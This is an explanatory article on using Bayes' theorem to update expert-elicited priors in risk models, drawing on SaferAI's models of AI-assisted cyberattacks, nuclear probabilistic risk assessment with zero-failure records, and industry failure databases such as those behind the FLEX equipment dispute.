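# Updating expert-elicited priors with sparse incident and evaluation data

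## Risk models, expert estimates and Bayes' theorem

A quantitative risk model estimates how much harm a hazard will cause and how uncertain that estimate is. Engineers have used such models for decades in nuclear power and aviation, and researchers have recently begun to build them for harms that people might cause with the help of AI. Many of the numbers in the AI risk models are expert judgments, because the harms are rare or have never happened. New evidence comes in small amounts, such as five consecutive failures by an AI system on a test, a trial with a few dozen volunteers that finds little effect, or a company's report of an attack. Analysts can use Bayes' theorem to revise an expert's number when they get such evidence, and nuclear risk analysts worked out long ago how to apply it to equipment that almost never fails.

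The models belong to a tradition called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which analysts split an accident into events, give each event a probability or frequency, and combine them. They do this because the accident itself is too rare to count. US aviation guidance asks that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 aircraft-years, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). No one can observe an aircraft for that long, but engineers can test its parts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large PRA, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the study showed that analysts could break a catastrophic failure into observable sub-events and combine their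 probabilities into an overall estimate.

Each uncertain quantity in a risk model is a node. A node may be a probability (the chance that an attacker completes a given step), a count (the number of attackers) or an amount of harm.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattack

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published one of the first sets of such models for AI in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, treat risk as frequency times probability of success times harm, and split frequency in two:

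expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success, so the expected loss is $10 million a year. Splitting the frequency of attempts into the number of groups and the attempts per group lets the analyst separate two effects of AI, which may draw in new attackers and let existing ones work faster.

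The probability of success needs the most detail. Murray and colleagues take the steps of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use, such as gaining initial access or moving sideways through a network. They keep a tactic only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack. The attacker must then succeed at every step, so the probability of success is a product:

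P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given that". An attack that needs five steps, each with a 60% chance of success, works about 8% of the time. Where either of two independent methods would complete a step, the model calculates that step's probability as P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B).

How finely to split a risk model into steps is a matter of judgment. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues argue that narrow questions are easier to answer and show where the risk comes from. They concede that a list of explicit pathways will miss some real ones, and that experts who picture different mechanisms for the same small step may give estimates that do not combine into a coherent attack.

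Each of the nine scenarios combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. The attackers range from amateurs who send phishing emails to a state's espionage service, and include ransomware gangs that attack small or large firms and groups that sabotage infrastructure. For each scenario, the researchers first used threat reports, case studies and past rates to estimate a baseline without useful AI, and had a cybersecurity expert review it. To test the review process, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is reassuring about gross errors, but the test involved only one reviewer and three falsified numbers.

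### Eliciting the values with AI

Past rates are of little help in estimating risk when attackers use AI, so SaferAI turned to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities and ranges from experts. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. They estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small enterprises, using the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first answered alone, giving four numbers per question: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed one another's reasons in an online workshop facilitated by experienced forecasters, and afterwards answered again alone.

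Experts estimated each node on the assumption that an AI system could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. With ten nodes and five difficulty levels, each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates per round, so human experts covered only one scenario. For the other eight, SaferAI prompted a language model to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Eight of the nine models therefore rely on simulated estimates, which differed most from the human ones on the quantities where the human experts also disagreed most with each other.

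The human answers were uneven too. One expert gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same figure at every level of capability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as one might hope. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

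The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each expert's numbers for each node so that a computer could combine them. They used the beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1, for probabilities, and the PERT distribution for counts and dollar amounts. PERT is a rescaled beta with a lowest value a, a most likely value m, a highest value b and a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which uses many random draws in place of a calculation that is too hard to do directly. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every node from that expert's distributions, and calculates the loss. Thousands of runs give a distribution of annual loss that reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among experts.

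SaferAI had not checked the models against incident data when it published them, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. A search found no later validation. The closest work reuses some of the estimates without testing them. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) build a similar model to compare AI companies' safety thresholds, and take the step probabilities for one class of attacker from SaferAI's ransomware scenario. They treat the result as a placeholder and describe all their parameter values as "author-calibrated priors".

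### Bayes' theorem and two update rules

A prior is the probability distribution for a quantity before new data are taken into account, and a posterior is the distribution afterwards. The link between them is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the quantity. Bayes' theorem states that the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. In symbols, with θ for the unknown quantity and x for the data:

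p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) × p(θ) / p(x)

The denominator p(x) is the probability of the data averaged over the whole prior, and it only makes the posterior add up to one.

Suppose testers try an attack step five times and fail each time. If the true chance of success is 5%, the probability of five failures is 0.95⁵, or 77%. At a true chance of 20% it is 33%, and at 50% it is 3%. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior at each value of θ by these likelihoods, so high values of θ lose most of their weight and low values gain weight.

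For most priors, this multiplication needs a computer. With a conjugate prior it can be done by hand, because the posterior has the same form as the prior and only the parameters change. Two pairs of prior and likelihood cover most of the cases a risk analyst meets.

| Unknown quantity | Prior | Data | Posterior | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success p | Beta(a, b) | k successes in n trials (binomial) | Beta(a + k, b + n − k) | (a + k)/(a + b + n) |
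| Event rate λ | Gamma(α, β) | x events in exposure t (Poisson) | Gamma(α + x, β + t) | (α + x)/(β + t) |

The beta rule works because multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds their exponents. The beta density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, and the likelihood of k successes in n trials is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The gamma rule works the same way for events that occur at random over time. Its data include an exposure, which is the operating time, demands or attempts over which the events were counted. If experts expect a certain kind of attack once every two years, an analyst might write this as Gamma(1, 2). One attack in the next three years then gives Gamma(2, 5), and the mean rate falls from 0.5 to 0.4 a year.

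An expert judges one step in the ransomware model 20% likely to succeed, and the analyst writes this as Beta(2, 8), whose mean is 2/10. Five trials then produce no success, so the posterior is Beta(2, 13), with a mean of 2/15, or 13%. The central 95% credible interval, the range that contains the unknown probability with 95% posterior probability, moves from about 3–48% to about 2–34%. The five failures reduce the estimate by a third. Because the model multiplies its steps, the expected loss also falls by a third if the other nodes stay the same. Beta(2, 8) carries as much weight as ten trials (its effective prior sample size). If the expert had held the 20% more firmly, the estimate would have moved less.

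Applying this to SaferAI's numbers takes some care, because the researchers read an expert's best guess as the most likely value of the distribution, not its mean. For Beta(2, 8) that value is 12.5%, so an expert whose best guess was 20% would need a different beta distribution, with a higher mean. The beta nodes are otherwise ready for updating. Murray and colleagues chose the beta family partly because it is conjugate, although the published analysis only samples forward from the fitted distributions and does not update them on observed successes or failures. The PERT nodes are not conjugate to Poisson counts, so an analyst who wanted to update the number of attempts would have to refit its distribution as a gamma or compute the update numerically. A node with nine experts has nine distributions. Each updates by the rule above, and Bayes' theorem also shifts weight toward the experts who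 had given the observed data a higher probability.

A harder problem is the assumption that the other nodes stay as they were. Most current models treat nodes as independent, so evidence about one doesn't change the estimates for the others. Jackson and colleagues consider this rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Five failures at one step should therefore lower the estimates for other steps too. But accounting for this would require estimating the correlation between each pair of nodes, and ten nodes have 45 pairs.

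### Three kinds of sparse evidence

The update rules assume that the trials measure the quantity the node represents, which is seldom true for AI risks. The evidence comes from capability evaluations, uplift studies and incidents, and each measures that quantity imperfectly for a different reason.

Evaluations, which test what an AI system can do, are the cheapest source of data, but realistic ones yield few trials. In one cyber range, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts in spring 2026. Anterola and colleagues put the exact confidence interval for its success rate at roughly 3% to 56%. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the UK's AI Security Institute first reported three completions in ten, and a later evaluation found six. The results also depend on the computing budget, since success rates were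 still rising at the largest budget tested. Even a precise rate would describe an AI system on a test network, whereas a node in a risk model describes criminals facing real defenders. Evaluations are better evidence that a capability exists than of how often someone will use it to do harm.

Uplift studies come closer. They measure uplift, the change in a person's success at a harmful or related task caused by access to an AI system, by comparing people who have the system with people who do not. Such studies are expensive, and each result concerns a particular AI system that newer ones soon replace. Some studies are impossible. Murray and colleagues note, for example, that nobody can run a realistic trial in which a state's best hackers attack espionage targets.

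Of the three, only incidents involve actual harm. They are scarce, and the denominator that both update rules need is usually missing, because attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes. Victims also have reasons not to report attacks. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in reported cybercrime losses in 2024, while an early 2026 estimate that Anterola and colleagues use puts worldwide damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The second figure covers more countries and includes spending on defence, so under-reporting doesn't account for the whole gap, but the gap gives an idea of how much the choice of count matters. Reports also rarely establish what part AI played.

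### Validating and updating the models

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, who placed validation and updating among the least developed parts of the field. Four of the paper's eleven authors work at SaferAI, so some of the criticism applies to their own models. Modellers usually validate a risk model by comparing its past predictions with what happened, as insurers can do with flood records. Jackson and colleagues find that AI risk modelling has no equivalent. The catastrophes being modelled have not occurred, near misses are poorly documented, and even for ordinary cybercrime, damage estimates vary widely between sources.

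The workshop did not resolve this, but it produced some partial remedies. A modeller can vary each input and see how far the final estimate moves, which shows where an error would matter most, although a stable model may still be wrong. Validating one piece at a time is more promising in principle. An uplift trial that matches a node can test the experts' estimate for it, and the paper recommends making that comparison before adding the result to the model. The order matters because a posterior that already includes the trial result will naturally agree with it better than the original estimate did. Murray and colleagues had proposed something similar for SaferAI's models, which was to register predictions before cyber uplift studies and then check them against the results.

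The participants wanted modellers to record the assumptions behind every parameter, with the evidence for each and the level of confidence in it, so that modellers would know which numbers to revisit when new information arrived. The participants disagreed on how often to update. Most preferred to update when the evidence changes, rather than only on a fixed schedule. Examples include when a company releases a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack is discovered or evaluation results come out. Some doubted that the field has enough staff to keep up with that pace.

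## Updating one parameter from few or no failures

The simplest update concerns one parameter, such as the yearly rate of a rare accident, for which an analyst has a prior and a short operating record. The *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003) sets out the methods that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses. Once the analyst has chosen a prior, only calculation remains, but when the record contains one failure or none, much of the answer depends on that choice.

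### From an expert's median to a lognormal prior

Experts on rare events often think in orders of magnitude. An engineer might say that a pipe breaks about once in 1,000 years, give or take a factor of ten. A lognormal distribution represents such a statement well because rates ten times higher and ten times lower than the median are equally far from it on a log scale. A rate λ is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

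Analysts usually describe a lognormal by its median and its error factor (EF), which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. Smith and Koonce (2015), in *Bayesian Inference in Risk Assessment*, a training course for the NRC, give the conversions:

median = exp(μ)  EF = exp(1.645σ)  mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

The 1.645 is the number of standard deviations between the median of a normal distribution and its 95th percentile. For the engineer's pipe, the median is 0.001 a year and the error factor is 10, so the central 90% of the distribution runs from 0.0001 to 0.01. Then σ = ln(10)/1.645 = 1.40, and the mean is 0.001 × exp(0.98), or about 0.0027 a year. The mean is higher than the median because the distribution has a long upper tail. So if an expert says "once in 1,000 years" and means the median, the expected rate used to calculate expected loss is about once in 375 years.

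The lognormal is not conjugate to event counts, so the analyst has to compute the posterior numerically. This was a good reason to prefer a gamma prior until free sampling software made such calculations quick. Kelly and Smith's *Bayesian inference in probabilistic risk assessment* demonstrates this on a range of engineering problems. A lognormal also has no upper limit, which makes it awkward for a probability p, which cannot exceed 1. Putting the normal distribution on the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of on ln p avoids this.

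### Jeffreys and constrained noninformative priors

An analyst who has no expert, or who distrusts the one available, may want a prior that leaves the result to the data. A uniform prior looks like the obvious candidate. However, a prior that is uniform for the rate is not uniform for the logarithm of the rate or for the average time between events, so the answer would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. The physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives the same answer on every scale. For event counts it produces a density proportional to 1/√λ, which analysts write as Gamma(½, 0). This is not a true distribution, because its total probability is infinite, but the posterior is a perfectly ordinary one:

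Gamma(½, 0) + x events in exposure t → Gamma(x + ½, t)

For an event rate, the Jeffreys prior in effect adds half an event to the count and nothing to the exposure. For a probability, the prior is Beta(½, ½), and after k successes in n trials the posterior is Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½). Smith and Koonce note that the resulting intervals are close to conventional (frequentist) confidence intervals, which use no prior.

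The Jeffreys prior ignores even the order of magnitude of the quantity being estimated. Beta(½, ½) has a mean of 50%, which is far too high for a pump that fails about once in 1,000 starts, and with few data this mean still affects the result. *Constrained Noninformative Priors in Risk Assessment* (Atwood, 1996) defines a compromise, the constrained noninformative prior, which has whatever mean the analyst specifies and otherwise stays as close as possible to the Jeffreys prior. With a mean of m, it is Gamma(½, 1/(2m)) for a rate and, when m is small, approximately Beta(½, (1 − m)/(2m)) for a probability. The analyst uses the expert's mean but not the expert's confidence in it. By 2010 this was the most commonly used prior of its kind in nuclear work, according to *Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA* (Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros, 2010; PSA, probabilistic safety assessment,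 is another name for PRA).

### One event in 4.89 reactor-years

The handbook compares these priors using a plant that had one event of a certain kind in 4.89 reactor-years. An industry-wide distribution for the same kind of event, taken from records of other plants, is Gamma(1.53, 10.63), with a mean of 0.144 a year.

| Method | Prior | Posterior | Estimate (per year) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
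| Frequentist | none | none | 0.20 | 0.010 to 0.97 |
| Jeffreys | Gamma(0.5, 0) | Gamma(1.5, 4.89) | 0.31 | 0.036 to 0.80 |
| Industry | Gamma(1.53, 10.63) | Gamma(2.53, 15.52) | 0.16 | 0.038 to 0.36 |
| Constrained | Gamma(0.5, 3.47) | Gamma(1.5, 8.36) | 0.18 | 0.021 to 0.47 |

The Bayesian estimates are posterior means, and the frequentist one is 1/4.89. The Jeffreys estimate is the highest because its prior adds half an event, which matters a great deal when only one has occurred. The industry prior carries the weight of 10.63 years of observation, more than twice the plant's own record, so its posterior mean stays near the prior mean of 0.144 and its interval is the narrowest. The constrained prior has the same mean but the weight of only 3.47 years. Its estimate hardly differs from the industry one, but its interval is noticeably wider. The wider interval wastes information if the plant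 resembles the rest of the industry, while the narrower one overstates the precision if it does not.

Smith and Koonce give a similar example for a probability, in which a diesel generator fails to start once in 75 attempts. The posterior mean is 2.0% with the Jeffreys prior, 1.2% with a constrained prior whose mean is 1%, and 0.74% with an industry prior whose mean is 0.5%. The data alone would give an estimate of 1.3%.

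The constrained prior can outweigh strong contrary data even though it discards the expert's confidence. Kelly and colleagues consider a pump with a prior mean failure probability of 0.001 and 50 demands. If the pump failed on 25 of those demands, the posterior mean would be only about 0.05 with the constrained prior, compared with 0.5 with the Jeffreys prior, because the constrained prior puts almost no probability on values above 0.01. Comparing the data with the prior before the update would reveal the conflict. Kelly and colleagues also tried priors with heavier upper tails. The most extreme, which places a Cauchy distribution on the log-odds, moderates the estimate after zero or one failure, and the data dominate the estimate from the second failure onwards.

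### No loss-of-coolant accident in 2,102 reactor-years

In a small-break loss-of-coolant accident, a small pipe breaks and cooling water escapes from the reactor. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 gave this accident a median frequency of 0.001 a year with an error factor of 10, the same numbers as for the engineer's pipe above. The study had no such accidents at commercial plants to count. According to an NRC history of the estimates, it relied mainly on data from oil and gas pipelines, adjusted for the length of pipe, and also considered naval reactors, experimental reactors and other sources. US plants later accumulated 2,102 reactor-years without a small-break accident, and the handbook uses this record to update the 1975 prior.

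If the true rate is λ, the Poisson probability of no event in 2,102 years is exp(−2102λ), and the posterior is proportional to the lognormal prior density times this factor. The factor is 0.12 at the prior median of 0.001 and 0.004 at the prior mean of 0.0027, so the upper part of the prior loses nearly all its weight. Numerical integration gives a posterior mean of 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, about once in 2,900 years, with a 90% credible interval from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.8 × 10⁻⁴.

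Now suppose that the analyst wants to do the update by hand and replaces the lognormal with a gamma distribution that has the same mean and variance. For a lognormal, the variance is the squared mean times (exp(σ²) − 1), and for a gamma it is the squared mean divided by α. Equating the two gives

α = 1/(exp(1.96) − 1) = 0.164  β = α/mean = 0.164/0.00266 = 61.6

The posterior is Gamma(0.164, 2163.6). Its mean is 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ a year, less than a quarter of the lognormal result. Its 5th percentile is near 3 × 10⁻¹² a year, or one accident in about 300 billion years, a rate far too low to infer from 2,102 reactor-years of data.

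The cause lies in the priors, which agree in mean and variance but have very different shapes.

| Prior | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻² |
| Gamma, same mean and variance | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻² |

The mean and variance of a skewed distribution depend mostly on its upper tail, so matching them does little to constrain the lower part. A gamma distribution with a shape parameter far below 1 has a density that rises without limit towards zero. This one puts 47% of its probability below 10⁻⁴ a year, compared with 5% for the 1975 estimate. Before the update, this difference was hard to see in the mean, which came mostly from the large rates in the upper tail. Observing zero events made those large rates much less probable, so the updated means depended more on the lower parts of the priors, where the two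 differed.

A better gamma prior would match the two numbers the study supplied, the median and the 95th percentile. This gives approximately Gamma(0.44, 177), and the posterior mean becomes 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. The fit removes much of the discrepancy in the mean, but the 5th percentile is still about a hundred times lower than the lognormal one.

### What zero failures show

The likelihood, which here is the probability of seeing no accident in 2,102 reactor-years, is 12% if the rate is 10⁻³ a year, 81% if it is 10⁻⁴, 98% if it is 10⁻⁵ and 99.8% if it is 10⁻⁶. For lower rates, it is practically 100%. The record is therefore good evidence against rates of several per thousand years, but it is no help in distinguishing a rate of one in a million from one in a trillion. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is nearly constant at such low rates, so the lower tail of the posterior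 is the lower tail of the prior, rescaled.

Updating several priors on the same record makes this visible:

| Prior | 5th percentile | Posterior mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, median 10⁻³, EF 10 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Jeffreys | 9.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Constrained, same mean as the lognormal | 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Gamma, same median and 95th percentile | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
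| Gamma, same mean and variance | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The 95th percentiles differ by at most a factor of 2.4, but the 5th percentiles differ by a factor of more than ten million, entirely because of the analyst's choice of distribution.

The data do constrain the upper end. Setting exp(−λt) equal to 5% gives λ = 3.0/t. This result is known as the rule of three, because the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate after no events in exposure t is about 3/t. For the pipe breaks it is 3/2102, or 1.4 × 10⁻³ a year. Medical researchers use the same rule for probabilities, with the number of patients n in place of t. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication, provided that n is above 30. For fewer trials, the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is safer.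 Five failures in a row by an AI system give an upper bound of 45% on its success rate, where the rule of three would give 60%.

Putting the upper bound into the risk model instead of choosing a prior can understate the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example. A newborn was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The higher the test's false-positive rate, the less likely she was to have the disorder. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/13,000 on that rate. With this value, and a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000, her chance of being ill was about 2%. Winkler and colleagues instead consulted medical experts, chose the prior Beta(1, 999), and used the posterior mean of 1/14,000, which raised her chance of being ill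 to 5.3%.

When a model multiplies its nodes, using upper bounds makes the result too high by an amount nobody chose. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises the problem that pessimism compounds beyond the stated 5% level when an analyst combines probabilities. Take three attack steps, each with no success in ten trials. The exact upper bound for each is 26%, and the product of the three is 1.7%. With uniform priors, the posterior mean for each step is 1/12, and if the steps are independent, the product is 0.06%, thirty times lower. An analyst who wants a cautious figure should propagate the full distributions and take a high percentile of the result.

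Winkler and colleagues are equally critical of default priors. After ten trials without an event, the 95th percentile of the posterior can range from nearly zero to 24%, depending on which supposedly noninformative beta prior the analyst uses. They conclude that analysts should consider the particular case and choose an informative prior. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The selection of prior distributions by formal rules*, also warn against trusting any default when samples are small.

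Their own example shows that this advice also needs some care. An older contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new one has caused none in 167 patients. They give the new agent a prior mean of 0.15%, judge it 95% likely that the risk is below 0.75%, and fit Beta(0.042, 27.96). The posterior mean is 0.022%, a sevenfold reduction. Yet if the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. This weak evidence reduces the estimate so much because the first parameter, 0.042, puts most of the prior probability very close to zero, much as in the moment-matched gamma for pipe breaks. The two judgments that went into the prior were reasonable, but the lower tail came from the beta formula rather than from anyone's judgment.

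### An AI node with no recorded events

A similar situation arises in an AI risk model when a node represents a kind of attack that no one has recorded. Suppose experts put its rate at a median of 0.1 a year with an error factor of 10, and three years pass without a known case. The rule of three excludes only rates above one a year. Updating the lognormal prior lowers the mean from 0.27 to 0.10 a year. The 95th percentile drops by two-thirds, from 1.0 to 0.33, while the 5th percentile barely moves, from 0.010 to 0.008. This is sensible, because a short quiet period is evidence mainly against high rates.

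If the analyst used a gamma prior with the same mean and variance, the posterior mean would be 0.045 and the 5th percentile about 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. In a simulation of the kind that SaferAI runs, about 43% of the random draws for this node would be below one attack in 1,000 years, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 draws with the lognormal. A chart of the simulated losses would show a large chance of almost no risk, which neither the experts nor the three years of data support. For such a node the analyst can reasonably report the posterior mean and an upper percentile, and should attribute any lower limit to the experts. Repeating the update with a second distribution, fitted to the same percentiles, is an easy way to find out which results depend on the shape of the prior.

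A less obvious drawback of the constrained prior is that a run of zeros lowers its mean more easily, because it is weaker than the expert's prior. In the earlier example of an attack step, an expert's 20% in the form Beta(2, 8) fell to 13% after five failed trials. The approximation with ½ is poor for a mean as high as 20%, and the constrained prior is closer to Beta(0.32, 1.30). Five failures reduce its mean to 5%. An analyst who discards the expert's confidence to avoid overconfidence might therefore end up with a much more reassuring estimate. Five trials are not enough to justify such a drop if the expert had good reasons for the 20%.

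*Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014) describes another option, borrowing data from similar equipment, and finds that it often gives more accurate results than pessimistic bounds. For AI, it is hard to decide what counts as similar. The 2,102 reactor-years came from plants that changed slowly, so a quiet year in the 1970s was still informative about the 1990s. An attack rate may change with each new AI system, so three quiet years before a much more capable system appears may be weak evidence about the year after. The formula also assumes that any attack would have been noticed and reported. If only half of attacks were, three years without a report would count as a year and a half, and the upper bound would double to two a year.

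## Industry failure databases as a source of priors

The industry priors in the earlier examples came from records of failures at many plants. To build such a prior, analysts must decide what counts as a failure, which parts belong to the component, how often it started or ran, and how many years of records to include. If a technology is too new to have many records, they can borrow records from an older one. A dispute over portable generators and pumps at US nuclear plants shows how difficult borrowing can be.

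### From event reports to a distribution

US plants report equipment failures to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that keeps a shared database. According to the NRC's *Evidence and Estimation*, a lecture for risk analysts, some of this reporting is mandatory and some voluntary. Plants also file event reports with the NRC, which has more than 54,000 dating back to 1980. Both sources need interpretation, because plants use their own terminology and it is often unclear whether the equipment failed. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, which analyses the data for the NRC, therefore review and recode the records.

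The rules for what counts as a failure can be quite detailed. *FLEX Equipment Data Collection and Analysis* (Degonish, 2022) gives rules for portable equipment that largely follow the NRC's handbook. If operators shut down a diesel generator because a fuel leak might start a fire, the analyst counts a failure. A small oil leak does not count if the generator could have kept running in a real emergency. A start that takes slightly longer than the specified ten seconds does not count either, and neither does the loss of one of two redundant starter motors. Repeated failures from one cause within about a day count as one failure.

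The component boundary determines which component a failure counts against. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021), which provides the current US estimates, counts a circuit breaker that supplies a single pump as part of the pump, but one that distributes power around the plant as a separate component. A risk model that uses the pump's failure rate and also has a node for the pump's breaker would count the breaker's failures twice.

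The exposure can be just as uncertain as the failure count. Sequencers, which connect equipment to emergency generators in the right order, failed six times between 2006 and 2020. Ma and colleagues write that they assumed one full test per generator every 18 months, which comes to 2,340 tests for 234 generators over 15 years. Their table instead lists 61,363 demands, the same number it lists for generator starts. With the Jeffreys prior, the first count gives a failure probability of 0.28% and the second gives 0.011%.

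The generators themselves failed to start 136 times in those 61,363 demands. The published distribution is Beta(23.8, 10,700), with a mean of 0.22% and a 90% interval from 0.15% to 0.30%. The analysts allowed for differences between plants, which made the interval wider than the 0.19% to 0.25% they would have got by treating the data as one large sample. The prior is still equivalent to about 10,700 demands. A generator receives about 17 demands a year, so a plant with two generators would take about three centuries to accumulate that many. Two failures in three years, or 105 demands, would raise the plant's estimate only from 0.22% to 0.24%.

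### From expert estimates to operating records

Early US sources relied much more on judgment. For the Reactor Safety Study, analysts chose a median and a range for each component after looking at nuclear and other industrial experience. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published a guide to failure rates, IEEE Standard 500, in 1977 and revised it in 1984. Many of its figures came from surveys of experts. Engineers could use such tables to assess a plant that had no records of its own, but they had no failure counts to combine with new data.

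*Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (NUREG/CR-6928; Eide, Wierman and colleagues, 2007) gave the NRC's risk models a common set of estimates, mostly from operating records. It typically used data from 1998 to 2002. Idaho National Laboratory's first two updates also started from 1998 but extended the data to 2010 and then 2015.

For the 2020 update, Idaho moved the starting date as well and used only the latest 15 years, 2006 to 2020. The change followed comments from the industry, according to the NRC's web page for these data, *Industry Average Parameter Estimates*. Plants had become more reliable, so old failures made current equipment look worse than it was. A shorter window reduces this bias but leaves fewer failures to count. The mean probability that an emergency diesel generator fails to start fell by about a quarter, from 0.29% in the 2015 update (cited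 in Gentillon, Atwood and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluation of Weakly Informed Priors for FLEX Data*). The 2020 update also corrected errors, which may explain some of the decrease.

Fifteen years of data is too little for some equipment. The relief valve estimates use data from 1988 onward and count only real demands, because tests may not reproduce emergency conditions. In 33 years, the safety valves on the reactor coolant system of one reactor type faced four real demands and failed to close again after two of them. The published mean failure probability is only 4.1%, because these data were combined with a prior whose mean was about 0.9%, calculated backwards from the posterior. Even this mature database estimates some rates by scaling those of another kind of event. The table gives no failure counts for valve ruptures, and their mean rates are set at 2% of the small-leak rate for internal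 leaks and 7% for external leaks.

The updates also changed how Idaho treats uncertainty. The 2007 report had used a simplified constrained noninformative prior for some components so that individual plants could easily update it with their own data. Ma and colleagues report that these wide distributions made estimates of core damage frequency too uncertain, and that Idaho switched to updating the Jeffreys prior with industry-wide counts. A prior designed for plants to update may be too wide for a model that uses it without updating.

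The NRC's page, last revised in January 2025, lists no newer set of component estimates. Narrower studies are more recent. Idaho National Laboratory's *System Study* of emergency power, for example, uses data up to 2024 from 93 reactors.

The Nordic T-Book covers Swedish nuclear plants and the Olkiluoto plant in Finland, and gives estimates for individual plants as well as a generic distribution. OREDA, a project that oil companies began in the early 1980s, collects data on offshore equipment from maintenance records. It separates critical failures from degraded and incipient ones, so it still provides failure data where critical failures are rare.

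### The dispute over portable emergency equipment

In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered US plants to prepare for extreme events that cut off both AC power and cooling water. Plants bought portable generators, pumps and compressors for a programme called FLEX. They needed failure probabilities for this equipment to include it in their risk models. The Electric Power Research Institute led the work at first, and the Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group took over in 2017 (Montecalvo, 2020, *NRC's audit results for the PWROG's FLEX OpE data collection and analysis*).

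The owners' draft of 2020 divided the equipment into 16 classes by type and by voltage or pressure, and estimated failures to start and failures to run for each. Medium-voltage diesel generators had 2,346 demands, but one class of pump had none. If a class had fewer than 50 demands or 100 running hours, the owners borrowed the distribution for similar equipment permanently installed at plants. They expected portable equipment to be less reliable and harder to use, so they multiplied the mean and standard deviation by 4. They then multiplied the variance by another factor, E, which they chose separately for each case. For a gamma prior, the two steps together amount to

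Gamma(α, β) → Gamma(α/E, β/(4E))

The multiplier of 4 moves the distribution to higher rates without changing its shape, and E makes it wider relative to its mean. The owners set E by trial and error, raising it until the posterior had a width they considered reasonable, with the square root of the ratio of the 95th to the 5th percentile between 5 and 10.

Gentillon and colleagues, who reviewed the draft for the NRC, objected most strongly to this tuning. A prior must not depend on the data that will update it, but the owners adjusted the prior after seeing the posterior. The procedure also defeats the purpose of collecting data, because more observations should narrow the posterior, and under the owners' rule a narrow posterior was a reason to widen the prior again. The reviewers also found a calculation error that made all four failure-to-start priors narrower than the owners intended.

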